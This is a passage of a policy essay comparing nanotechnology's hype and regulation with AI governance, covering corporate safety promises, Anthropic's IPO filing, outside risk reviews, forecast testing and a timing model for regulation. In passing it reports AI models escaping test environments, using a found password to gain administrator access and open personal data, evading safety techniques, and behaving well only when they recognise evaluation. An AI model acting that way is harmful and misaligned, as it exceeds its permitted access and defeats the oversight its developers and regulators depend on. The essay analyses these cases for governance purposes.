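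The same essay argues that nanotechnology survived the failure of its most famous promise, tiny robots, because its useful products never depended on them. Television makers could sell screens containing quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres across that glow in different colours, without mentioning nanotechnology. AI companies would find it harder to drop the idea of a thinking machine, because they sell chatbots that seem to think. The essay predicts that valuations would fall violently if investors stopped believing in AGI. That is speculative, but it suggests that AI companies have more to lose if their largest promise fails than nanotechnology firms did.

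AI is easier to supervise than nanotechnology in one respect, because it has few leading developers. The EPA spent years trying to find out who was making nanomaterials, while a government can quickly list the main AI developers. This advantage shrinks once copies of a model spread, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up most of a trained model, can run it on suitable computers without the developer's permission.

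Neither technology went through a general safety review before sale. The AI Now Institute contrasts AI with medicine, where the FDA requires companies to produce evidence that a drug is safe and works. AI companies have preferred "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The institute objects that companies choose their own measures, and that testers look for weaknesses without checking whether the product does what its maker claims. Outside evaluators now do more of this testing, but they usually still depend on the company for access.

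The biggest difference may be how fast the technology changes. A carbon nanotube made in 2004 was the same material in 2014, so a slow test could still give useful results. An AI developer may have replaced a model several times before officials agree on how to test it. A 15-year lag would therefore damage AI regulation more than it damaged nanomaterial regulation, even if the dangers were equally serious.

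### Companies that warn about their own products

Nanotechnology companies generally played down danger. Campaigners objected at the time to assurances that the technology was safe and that its developers knew what they were doing. When the European Chemicals Agency tried to distinguish nanoscale forms of a substance by size, shape and coating, two industry associations challenged it and won on procedural grounds. But Klaessig, who represented the chemical company Degussa on an industry panel, recalls that the panel raised health and environmental concerns with the NNI and the EPA.

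The heads of the leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation. Nuclear physics is a closer precedent for this than nanotechnology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to alert officials to the danger of an atomic bomb before one existed, and to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. He had limited success at best. But Szilárd did not run a nuclear company, so officials had less reason to question his motives than they do with AI executives.

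A company can benefit from warning about its own product. The warning suggests to investors that the product is powerful, and it may lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of Worldcoin, another of Sam Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and payment system for a world changed by AI. Altman was in effect selling a remedy for a problem that his other company was helping to create. But commercial advantage does not fully explain these warnings, because researchers with nothing to sell give similar ones, and some companies support rules that would be expensive for them.

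The information that comes with the warnings matters more to a regulator than the warnings themselves. OpenAI reported the July break-in to both the European Commission's AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Few nanotechnology companies volunteered comparable information about their own materials. AI companies still withhold some information, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of METR's strongest evidence, but officials know far more about the dangers of today's models than they knew about those of nanotubes in 2005.

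### An assembler and a working model

Drexler's assembler never had a working precursor. However, in a famous 1989 demonstration, two IBM researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a surface, one at a time, to spell out "IBM". The work took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the demonstration left open whether a machine could join atoms into useful materials. No series of improving machines followed from which an official could have estimated how far away an assembler was.

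AI has such a series, because researchers can give successive models the same mathematics problems or programming tasks and see how much better each one does. The models are also products, so a regulator can test them directly, whereas the National Research Council had no assembler to test in 2006.

Rising scores still do not prove that AGI is next, because the scale may leave out something essential. Nordmann made the same objection to forecasts of mind-reading devices, and Hassabis thinks AI may still need a breakthrough or two. But sceptics of AGI now have to say what is missing and why further progress will not supply it, whereas supporters of assemblers had to explain how the first one could exist.

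### Is AGI "deep hype"?

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI differs from an ordinary overpromised product. Ordinary hype is fairly short-lived, and disappointment often follows. In deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so their claims are "nearly impossible to verify in the present". He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what it means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters fill these gaps with stories that sound like established science and attract money and attention.

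This describes some of the AI industry's claims very well. Nobody can check today whether AGI will benefit "all of humanity" or help people colonise the galaxy.

The comparison fits poorly with AI forecasts that give dates. Belsunces Gonçalves himself cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The paper also describes AGI as an "ever-receding technological horizon". If AGI were receding, the industry's predicted dates should have moved later over time. But fifteen years after Legg's estimate, the heads of the leading companies still give dates close to his. They may all be wrong, but anyone can check in 2028 or 2030, and some of their shorter-term forecasts have already come true.

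The paper also says that AGI is "not technically feasible", but its evidence shows only that experts disagree. Several researchers it cites think that current methods cannot produce AGI, while others think that language models already amount to it. The paper accepts that ordinary AI has produced tangible results but treats AGI as almost entirely speculative. That distinction was easier to defend before AI began solving famous problems in mathematics.

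The theory is also hard to disprove, because both optimistic promises and warnings of extinction count as deep hype. Under the theory, a near date for AGI creates urgency and a distant one avoids accountability. If nothing a company leader could say about AGI would count against the theory, it cannot help an official tell a sound forecast from an unsound one. It is more useful for describing particular claims that lack a date, an agreed definition and a test.

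### What one history can show

Nanotechnology is a single case, so it can only show that something is possible and how it happened. The EPA's experience shows that companies do not always volunteer safety data when officials ask for it. We cannot infer from it how often voluntary schemes fail, or what would have happened if the agency had made reporting compulsory in 2005. France's compulsory scheme gives a partial answer, for one country and from 2013 onward.

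Researchers have examined these limits more closely for nuclear weapons, the most popular comparison for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object most to proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, unlike uranium, which is physical and hard to make. Governments also broadly agreed about the danger of atomic bombs after Hiroshima but have not reached similar agreement about AI.

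Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. This is a reasonable defence, but Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so the writers it included were likely to think the comparison was useful. She also acknowledges that we cannot rerun history with a different policy, and that the surviving record may be biased.

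The conclusion can depend largely on which case is chosen. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules, and because they differ from one another. His account of encryption is a useful corrective to the story of nanotechnology. From the late 1970s, the US government restricted the spread of strong encryption, and for about two decades it treated encryption products as munitions. Determined foreign users got them anyway, and American software companies appear to have lost sales. The rules also encouraged engineers to include deliberately weak encryption in technical standards. In 2023, researchers found security flaws linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use.

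Someone who studied only nanotechnology would probably conclude that governments should regulate sooner, while someone who studied only encryption might conclude that they should hold back. Vermeer would instead match the rule to the technology's features. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and scarce equipment, governments may be able to control it somewhat as they control nuclear material. If it becomes cheap and easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be a better comparison.

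### What biotechnology would suggest instead

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer, so they voluntarily halted certain experiments. In 1975, about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer calls this a success, and the agreement came before anyone was known to have been hurt. AI developers could follow this precedent by pausing the riskiest research until they agree on precautions.

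The precedent has not held up well even within biology. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited, despite national rules and public warnings from other scientists. Some colleagues knew of his work and did not stop it. AI developers are also under far more commercial pressure than the biologists of 1975 were, and a company that paused alone could lose customers to competitors.

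In biotechnology, the FDA makes a company test a new drug in stages, beginning with small trials, and can stop the testing at each stage. Klaessig links this to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, the bioethics scholar Alta Charo distinguishes a hazard, which could cause harm, from a risk, which also depends on whether people are exposed to the hazard. An AI developer could apply both ideas by giving a new model to a few supervised users first and widening access as evidence accumulates.

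A careful review does not guarantee public acceptance. French regulators accepted a genetically modified maize, but the prime minister overturned their decision. Klaessig thinks that once ordinary consumers were affected, the biologists and their regulators were too confident in a system they had designed for clinics and fields. AI reached a billion people much faster than modified crops did, so a small trial may be a poor guide to what happens after release.

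### Lessons that survive the differences

Governments should not rely on companies to volunteer basic facts. AI companies, like makers of nanomaterials, have a commercial reason not to look too hard for hazards in their own products. So far they have been more forthcoming than nanomaterial makers were, but they can stop whenever disclosure becomes too expensive. Collecting the information would also be cheaper than it was for nanomaterials, because there are so few leading AI developers.

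A definition that helps to raise money may be useless in a law. Klaessig describes how standards committees struggled with the NNI's "unique phenomena" and ended up with definitions that emphasised size. The European Commission dropped "approximately" from its size range because the word was unenforceable, and added a rule about the distribution of particle sizes. Definitions of AGI come from company charters, contracts and research papers. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would leave judges to decide what counts as AGI, which experts still dispute.

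It also helps to find out early who will make the practical decisions. Interviews with 19 people in the construction industry showed that building codes would strongly affect whether builders used nanomaterials, which studies of laboratories could easily have missed. For driverless cars, Klaessig expects insurers to matter, because someone has to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software company pays for a crash. Standards bodies also matter, as the EU found when its own missed their deadline and the duties for high-risk AI were delayed.

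Finally, officials can limit exposure before they agree on a definition or fully understand a hazard. The EPA did this with carbon nanotubes when it restricted releases and required respirators, and it could exempt firms that showed their manufacturing process exposed neither workers nor the environment. A regulator could require an AI developer to keep an untested model away from the open internet and from laboratory equipment until the developer had shown that its containment worked. The two would not have to agree on whether the model was close to AGI.

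## Which promises can a regulator act on, and which delay action?

An agency that keeps an untested AI model off the open internet is acting on a claim about what the model might do. Officials can act on an uncertain claim, but only if it is specific enough for them to know what to restrict. Many promises about nanotechnology and AI are too vague for that, and some mainly give officials a reason to wait.

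### Testing a promise

Lucivero and colleagues use different tests for whether a technology will work, whether people will use it and whether it is wanted. Their example is a chip that Dutch researchers hoped would let men test their fertility at home. The chip counts sperm by detecting a change in electrical resistance as each cell passes an electrode. Judging whether it will work means asking whether it can tell sperm from other particles, and judging whether men will use it means asking who hands it out and how often a man must repeat the test. Its developers promised more privacy, but they also expected a gynaecologist to give the user his results, so a man who hoped to avoid the clinic might be disappointed.

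Lucivero and colleagues suggest putting each question to people who know enough to doubt the developers' answer. Engineers can judge the electronics, while doctors and patients can judge the plan for the clinic. Visiting the laboratory also helps, because researchers there discuss problems that they leave out of press releases. Lucivero and colleagues think promoters usually overstate what a technology will do and give too little thought to how it might change people's values. The contraceptive pill, for example, changed what many people thought about sex.

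Collingridge's test applies to the official's decision as well as to the promise. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can't prove a theory true but can discover that it is false. Officials who know little about a technology's effects can't prove in advance that they are right either. So Collingridge wanted them to choose decisions that are easy to correct and whose mistakes would show up soon, and then to look for those mistakes.

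Suppose an agency expects AI agents to cause many accidents and requires companies to report them. After a year or two, the reports will show whether the agency was roughly right, and it can drop the requirement if it was wrong. If the agency instead expects AI to cure cancer and exempts medical AI from testing, it may never collect evidence that it was wrong.

Officials should also ask what the speaker would lose if the prediction failed, which is often more informative than asking what the speaker would gain if people believed it.

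### Ranking six kinds of promise

Most promises about nanotechnology and AI fall into one of six kinds. The table starts with the kind that gives a safety regulator the most to act on.

| Promise | Nanotechnology example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Something already in use will prove hazardous | Long carbon nanotubes may harm people as asbestos does | AI agents may break into real systems |
| A measured trend will continue | Chip features will keep shrinking | AI will write a growing share of AI companies' code |
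| A milestone that outsiders can check will arrive by a certain date | Prototypes made of many nanoscale parts, around 2010 | AI replaces the work of all software developers by January 2027 |
| Companies will hold back, test or disclose without being forced to | Manufacturers will volunteer safety data | The White House commitments of 2023 |
| Something with no agreed definition will arrive | The "next industrial revolution" | AGI within five years |
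| Future benefits justify holding back rules | Nanotechnology might feed the hungry, so halting it is unethical | A cure could offset catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act's standard |

This ranking is based on whether a promise identifies something to restrict, measure or build, and on how soon an official would notice that it was false. Ranking promises by how much is at stake would put AGI first, but an official can't decide what to do from the stakes alone. Because this ranking leaves out the stakes, even the worst danger can rank low.

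Regulators can act first on claims about existing systems, because inspectors can examine those systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions when the company's models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. A regulator could require developers to confirm that their test environments are sealed and to report any escapes.

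That response might be too narrow. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so a rule aimed at its mistake could miss the next mistake. Officials would also depend on how well a company searches its own records. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

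A measured trend is nearly as useful, because officials can keep collecting the data. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An agency could reasonably respond by hiring people who can inspect AI-written software. But officials can follow a number and forget what they wanted it to measure. Claude's share of the code can't exceed 100%, so it has little room to rise, and shipping eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress. Nanotechnology's sales figures had a similar weakness, since some of the growth came from relabelling chips.

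A dated milestone has less evidence to support it than a trend, because much of the evidence arrives only at the deadline. In January 2027 anyone will be able to see whether software developers still have work. Until then, an official can ask the company for its reasoning and schedule a review. Afterwards, the official can give the company's next forecast more or less weight, depending on the result. For instance, when Roco's date for complex nanoscale systems passed without them, officials had good reason to postpone planning for the next stage he had predicted. The main mistake is to do nothing until the date arrives. A company may also meet the wording of a milestone without achieving much, especially if it judges its own results.

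Promises of restraint rank high among those a regulator can act on because legislators can turn them into duties. A company that promises to let outsiders test its models, for example, has conceded that such testing is possible. The voluntary schemes for nanomaterials revealed little about safety, though, and a promise left voluntary can delay action more effectively than any other kind, because officials can point to a signed agreement and feel that they have dealt with the problem.

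A promise that something undefined will arrive justifies only general preparation. An agency can hire technical staff who would be useful whatever arrives, or pay for research that makes the claim easier to test, as the National Research Council recommended for assemblers. But it should not leave judges to define AGI or wait until experts agree on a definition.

Promises of future benefits rank last, although many of the benefits may be real. *The Economy of Promises* describes a plan in which the US National Cancer Institute linked nanotechnology to the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The institute never wrote that nanotechnology would achieve this, but a hurried reader could easily have thought so. The essay suggests that scientists excuse exaggerated claims about their own projects because they trust that science as a whole will bring benefits.

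AI research as a whole may well produce cures, but that is a poor argument against a safety rule because it gives an agency no reason to exempt one particular model from a test. The agency needs to know which benefit the rule would delay, and for how long. If a three-month test would delay a promising medical model, the agency could let a few hospitals use it under supervision in the meantime.

### What companies tell investors

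Anthropic's share offering lets us compare what its leaders say in public with what the company tells investors. Under American law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration document misstates or omits something important. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in a first public offering.

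Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The October filing is vaguer. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and elsewhere, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, ABC News, 2026), but that sentence doesn't specify who is worried or how worried they are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company mentions this danger only briefly and in the passive voice.

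The language about timing is also vague. Anthropic told investors that AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", but did not say when. Its later warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for faster research is closer to a forecast, but it concerns one company's research and gives no date for AGI.

The threat of lawsuits distorts filings, so the filing may not show what the company believes any more accurately than the speeches do. Investors are more likely to sue over a danger that the company left out than over one that never materialised, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of and avoid firm dates. In a September draft, Anthropic spent roughly 80 of 261 pages on risk factors, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). That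 difference may reflect both greater danger and more cautious lawyers.

Playing down the danger would also have been risky. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly said the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade was above 10%. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that if the filing had been milder, a current employee would have been on record contradicting it.

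The parts of the filing most useful to a regulator are about the present. Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment, roughly whether they behave as intended, "may decline as a result". An inspector could ask to see the evidence for these statements without taking a view on AGI.

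Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Officials who plan to require developers to buy insurance should therefore first find out whether any insurer would sell it.

Securities law protects investors, however, so a company might not have to disclose a danger that would mostly hurt the public and cost the company little. The Straits Times also notes that Anthropic did not say in the September draft how much it spends on safety research. Earlier that month, the company had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July, a figure that a safety regulator would want every quarter.

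### Do AI companies keep their promises of restraint?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what it promised.

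The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company could score zero and still have kept its word, because the companies had promised public reports for only one of the eight commitments. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, but the study doesn't establish how many promises they kept.

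It is also hard to know whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, and might have done much of the same work anyway. The wording also made some promises easy to keep. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose models lagged behind the leaders had promised very little. The White House changed this when more companies joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

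Companies can also rewrite their own promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided it said so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping on its own would achieve little. By August it had also changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, and it listed these changes publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026). Some revisions may be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague. But both companies cited competition as a reason to loosen a promise, and a law that also bound their competitors would weaken that reason.

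Amodei's recent call for a slowdown has the same limitation. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay. The release did not break a promise, because Amodei had asked for collective action, but it shows that officials can't rely much on the essay alone.

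Anthropic's ownership offers limited reassurance. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit. Its founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. This structure should protect costly safety measures from impatient investors, but it also lets a few people decide whether to keep them.

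Companies sometimes keep such promises, or do more than they have to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models and was published with an outside review, as practice for obligations the company might take on later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

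Outside review has been less reassuring. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If the risk is low mostly because the models' abilities are limited, it may not stay low as they improve.

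This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. For its larger November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and METR shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 report. Gyges is more persuasive about METR's lack of power. METR can describe a weakness, but it can't order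 Anthropic to fix it, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

A company may also offer a new promise in exchange for weaker rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that Anthropic's draft federal bill was not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. Before accepting such an offer, legislators should compare it with the rules they would lose.

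### Testing a forecast about self-improving AI

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast is partly a dated milestone and partly an extrapolation, since he based it on how fast AI had been improving.

There is reasonable evidence that someone could build such a system. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and METR found signs that AI is speeding up the company's research. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, Marcus replied that the coding figures show a useful tool for human engineers, and that AGI will require new ideas. He is right that helping engineers differs from replacing them. But Clark is forecasting something narrower than AGI, because an AI could train a better model without being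 able to do everything a person can.

Whether the system would be used is easier to predict than it was for the fertility chip, because Anthropic would be building it for itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates the work of improving its models. The company would therefore have a strong reason to use a working system at once, though it might still keep people involved for safety.

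It is much less clear whether anyone should want this. In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned about the same trend and, according to Fortune, urged an industry-wide pause. Investors might welcome the speed, but people outside the company would share the risk without agreeing to it. Values could also shift, as Lucivero and colleagues would expect. Staff who get used to AI research may see human review as a needless delay, so officials should decide early which reviews they want to keep.

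Clark's forecast has a deadline, but the word "fully" needs a definition. If a person approves the budget or repairs a broken computer during training, people will disagree about whether the forecast came true. Even with a clear definition, a single outcome can't refute a 60% forecast.

One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. An official would need many scores to tell whether Clark is a good forecaster.

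An agency could act on the forecast in a way that is much easier to check, by requiring leading developers to report how much of their research AI does and how often people have to step in. If the figures barely changed by the end of 2028, officials would know that automation was moving more slowly than Clark expected, and they could drop the requirement without losing much. If they instead postponed rules on hiring software to concentrate on self-improving AI, they would have no comparable way to find out that they had made a mistake.

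Clark's forecast made Anthropic's technology sound valuable when the company was less than a year from selling shares to the public, but it also invited regulation that could be expensive for the company. He made the forecast in an interview, where he risked little by being wrong. Five months later, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, which supports the forecast's direction but not its date. The evidence is strong enough to justify reporting and inspection, but too weak for an agency to count on having until the end of 2028.

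### Do these tests favour dangers that are easy to measure?

Officials who ask for checkable claims may examine only what is easy to measure. European chemicals law had this problem with nanomaterials because it relied on tonnage, which is simple to record. An AI regulator might carefully count biased hiring decisions but neglect hidden goals in a model, because nobody has a reliable test for them.

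The problem could get worse as models improve. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which limits how well the company can assess their safety. A model that behaves well only during tests would produce reassuring data, and a regulator who trusted that data would be worse off than one with no data.

A regulator can check whether a decision has been carried out even when the danger behind it can't yet be checked. In 2004, the British academies advised treating nanotubes as hazardous, and an inspector could have checked whether factories followed that advice long before anyone knew whether the fibres caused disease.

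Officials can also treat a failure to measure as a reason to act. Jurkovic and colleagues showed that Anthropic's case against misalignment in its models was weak, though they did not show that the models were misaligned. An agency could respond by limiting what the models may do without supervision until the company has better evidence. This puts the burden on the developer, which knows more about its models and profits from them. It would also restrict some safe models, so the limits should be easy to lift.

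This approach works less well for gradual changes in society. In its filing, Anthropic warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power, but an inspector could not determine by testing a model when that had gone too far. Economists can measure some of that concentration, but their figures may arrive after the companies have become too powerful to regulate easily. Legislators can still set limits in advance, as they sometimes do for media ownership, but they would have to defend those limits as a political judgement about how much power a company should have.

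## When should a regulator act if the arrival date is disputed?

Officials who have decided to respond to an AI danger still have to choose when to start, and forecasters disagree about when it will arrive. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Officials can't settle that dispute, but they may not need to, because quite different dates can lead to the same decision.

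### A simple model of timing

The following model is only an illustration, with invented costs. Suppose a safeguard takes *L* years to build, and an agency can start now or wait *w* years. The safeguard works from year *L* if the agency starts now and from year *L* + *w* if it waits. Starting now helps only if the hazard arrives between those two dates, because neither choice provides a working safeguard before year *L* and both do after year *L* + *w*.

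Suppose also that the hazard has a constant yearly arrival rate, *r*. A rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance each year and an average wait of ten years. The chance that the hazard has still not arrived after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), so the chance that it arrives in the period when an early start helps is:

exp(−*rL*) − exp(−*r*(*L* + *w*))

An early start costs something. The agency pays to run the safeguard for *w* extra years, and it writes the rule when it knows less, so it is more likely to write a bad one. It should start now if the chance above is greater than:

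(yearly cost × *w* + extra expected cost of a bad rule) ÷ harm the safeguard would prevent

Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of three years and an agency is considering waiting two years. The safeguard costs 1 a year and would prevent harm of 100. Design mistakes have an expected cost of 5 if officials write the rule now and 2 if they write it in two years. Acting now therefore adds 2 for two more years of the safeguard and 3 for design mistakes, so the threshold is (2 + 3) ÷ 100, or 0.05.

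| Yearly arrival rate | Average wait for the hazard | Chance that starting now helps, *L* = 3 years | Chance that starting now helps, *L* = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.043 | 0.524 |

With the three-year safeguard, the agency should wait if the rate is 0.02 and start now if it is 0.10. At a rate of 1, the chance of helping falls below the threshold again, because the hazard will probably arrive before the safeguard is ready even if the agency starts now. A measure that takes six months has a 0.524 chance of helping at that rate, more than ten times the threshold. If the hazard is very near, measures that an agency can put in place within months are therefore better than a slow statute. If it is decades away, the lead time makes little difference.

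With these costs, the agency should start the three-year safeguard now if the average wait is anywhere between about 13 months and 36 years. If Christiano's one-in-three chance holds every year, starting now has a 0.165 chance of helping. Ord's median of 2038 gives 0.092, and the researchers' median of 2047 gives 0.058. The forecasts are of different events, so the comparison is rough, but all three favour starting now. The survey's median of 2116 for the full automation of labour gives only 0.015, so someone worried about that event alone could wait.

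The estimate of harm can matter more than the date. If the safeguard would prevent harm of 50 instead of 100, the threshold for acting doubles to 0.10, and the regulator would wait under either Ord's date or the survey's date of 2047.

The model is heavily simplified. It assumes a constant arrival rate, although many forecasters think the chance of AGI rises as research advances. It assumes that the safeguard works perfectly once ready and that a late one is worthless because the hazard strikes only once, but a late law could still limit later damage. It also treats the lead time as certain, whereas the EPA's reporting rule for nanomaterials came years later than planned. Finally, it measures all costs and harms on one scale, even though companies may pay for the safeguard while the public suffers the harm.

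If the rate is constant, an agency that waits two years and learns nothing will face the same calculation again, so it will keep waiting for ever. Waiting makes sense only if the agency expects to learn something in the meantime.

### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out what that learning is worth in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. Someone who has to decide today should build the dam, because the valley is worth only 9 on average. If they could learn the valley's value first, they would keep it half of the time and build the dam the other half, for an average of 14. The gain of 4 over building today is the option value of leaving the valley alone, which exists because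 the dam can be built later but the flooding can't be undone.

Both opponents and supporters of early AI regulation can use this argument. Opponents say that a statute is hard to repeal, so legislators should wait until they know more. Supporters answer that a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights. The argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, provided that officials learn something in the meantime. For instance, a required three-month delay before a company publishes the weights of a powerful model is easy to lift and gives testers time to look for dangers.

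Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to whole industries in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might prove dangerous, and some sectors that adopt it can't easily go back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as confidence in its safety grows. Firms left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

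Their most surprising result is that slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, so there is more to lose by committing before the danger is understood. If the damage from AI grows in this way, a forecast of rapid progress is a poor argument for light rules. But the result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how the damage from AI grows. Slow adoption may also slow learning if people discover problems mainly by using the technology. And a rule about adoption would not cover accidents during internal tests, such as OpenAI's July break-in.

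### How much evidence should a regulator need?

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that officials should base AI rules on evidence and use rules to produce it. They want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, test models before release and let outside researchers investigate without fear of being sued. They also warn that a demand for evidence should not become an excuse for doing nothing.

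In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that calls for more evidence can be an excuse to delay regulation, as they were for defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s. A high standard of proof also makes regulators more likely to act on dangers that are easy to study than on those that are new or hard to measure. Casper and his colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals, mostly concerned with finding and studying risks.

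The two groups agree on most of what a government should do first. It is harder to decide what to do about a hazard that can't be confirmed or ruled out in time. A regulator that waits for a disaster will act too late to prevent it, but it still needs some evidence to choose between imagined disasters, as the grey goo scare showed.

A regulator could require stronger evidence for stricter measures. A credible warning might be enough to require reports from companies, while a ban on training new models should need much more. Reports also reduce the expected harm from a bad rule later, because officials learn how companies work before they write it.

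### Comparing the tools

The lead times below are rough judgements for a government that already has the legal power it needs. A new statute could add years.

| Tool | Lead time | Cost | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Months | Low | Easy |
| Independent auditors | One to three years | Moderate | Fairly easy |
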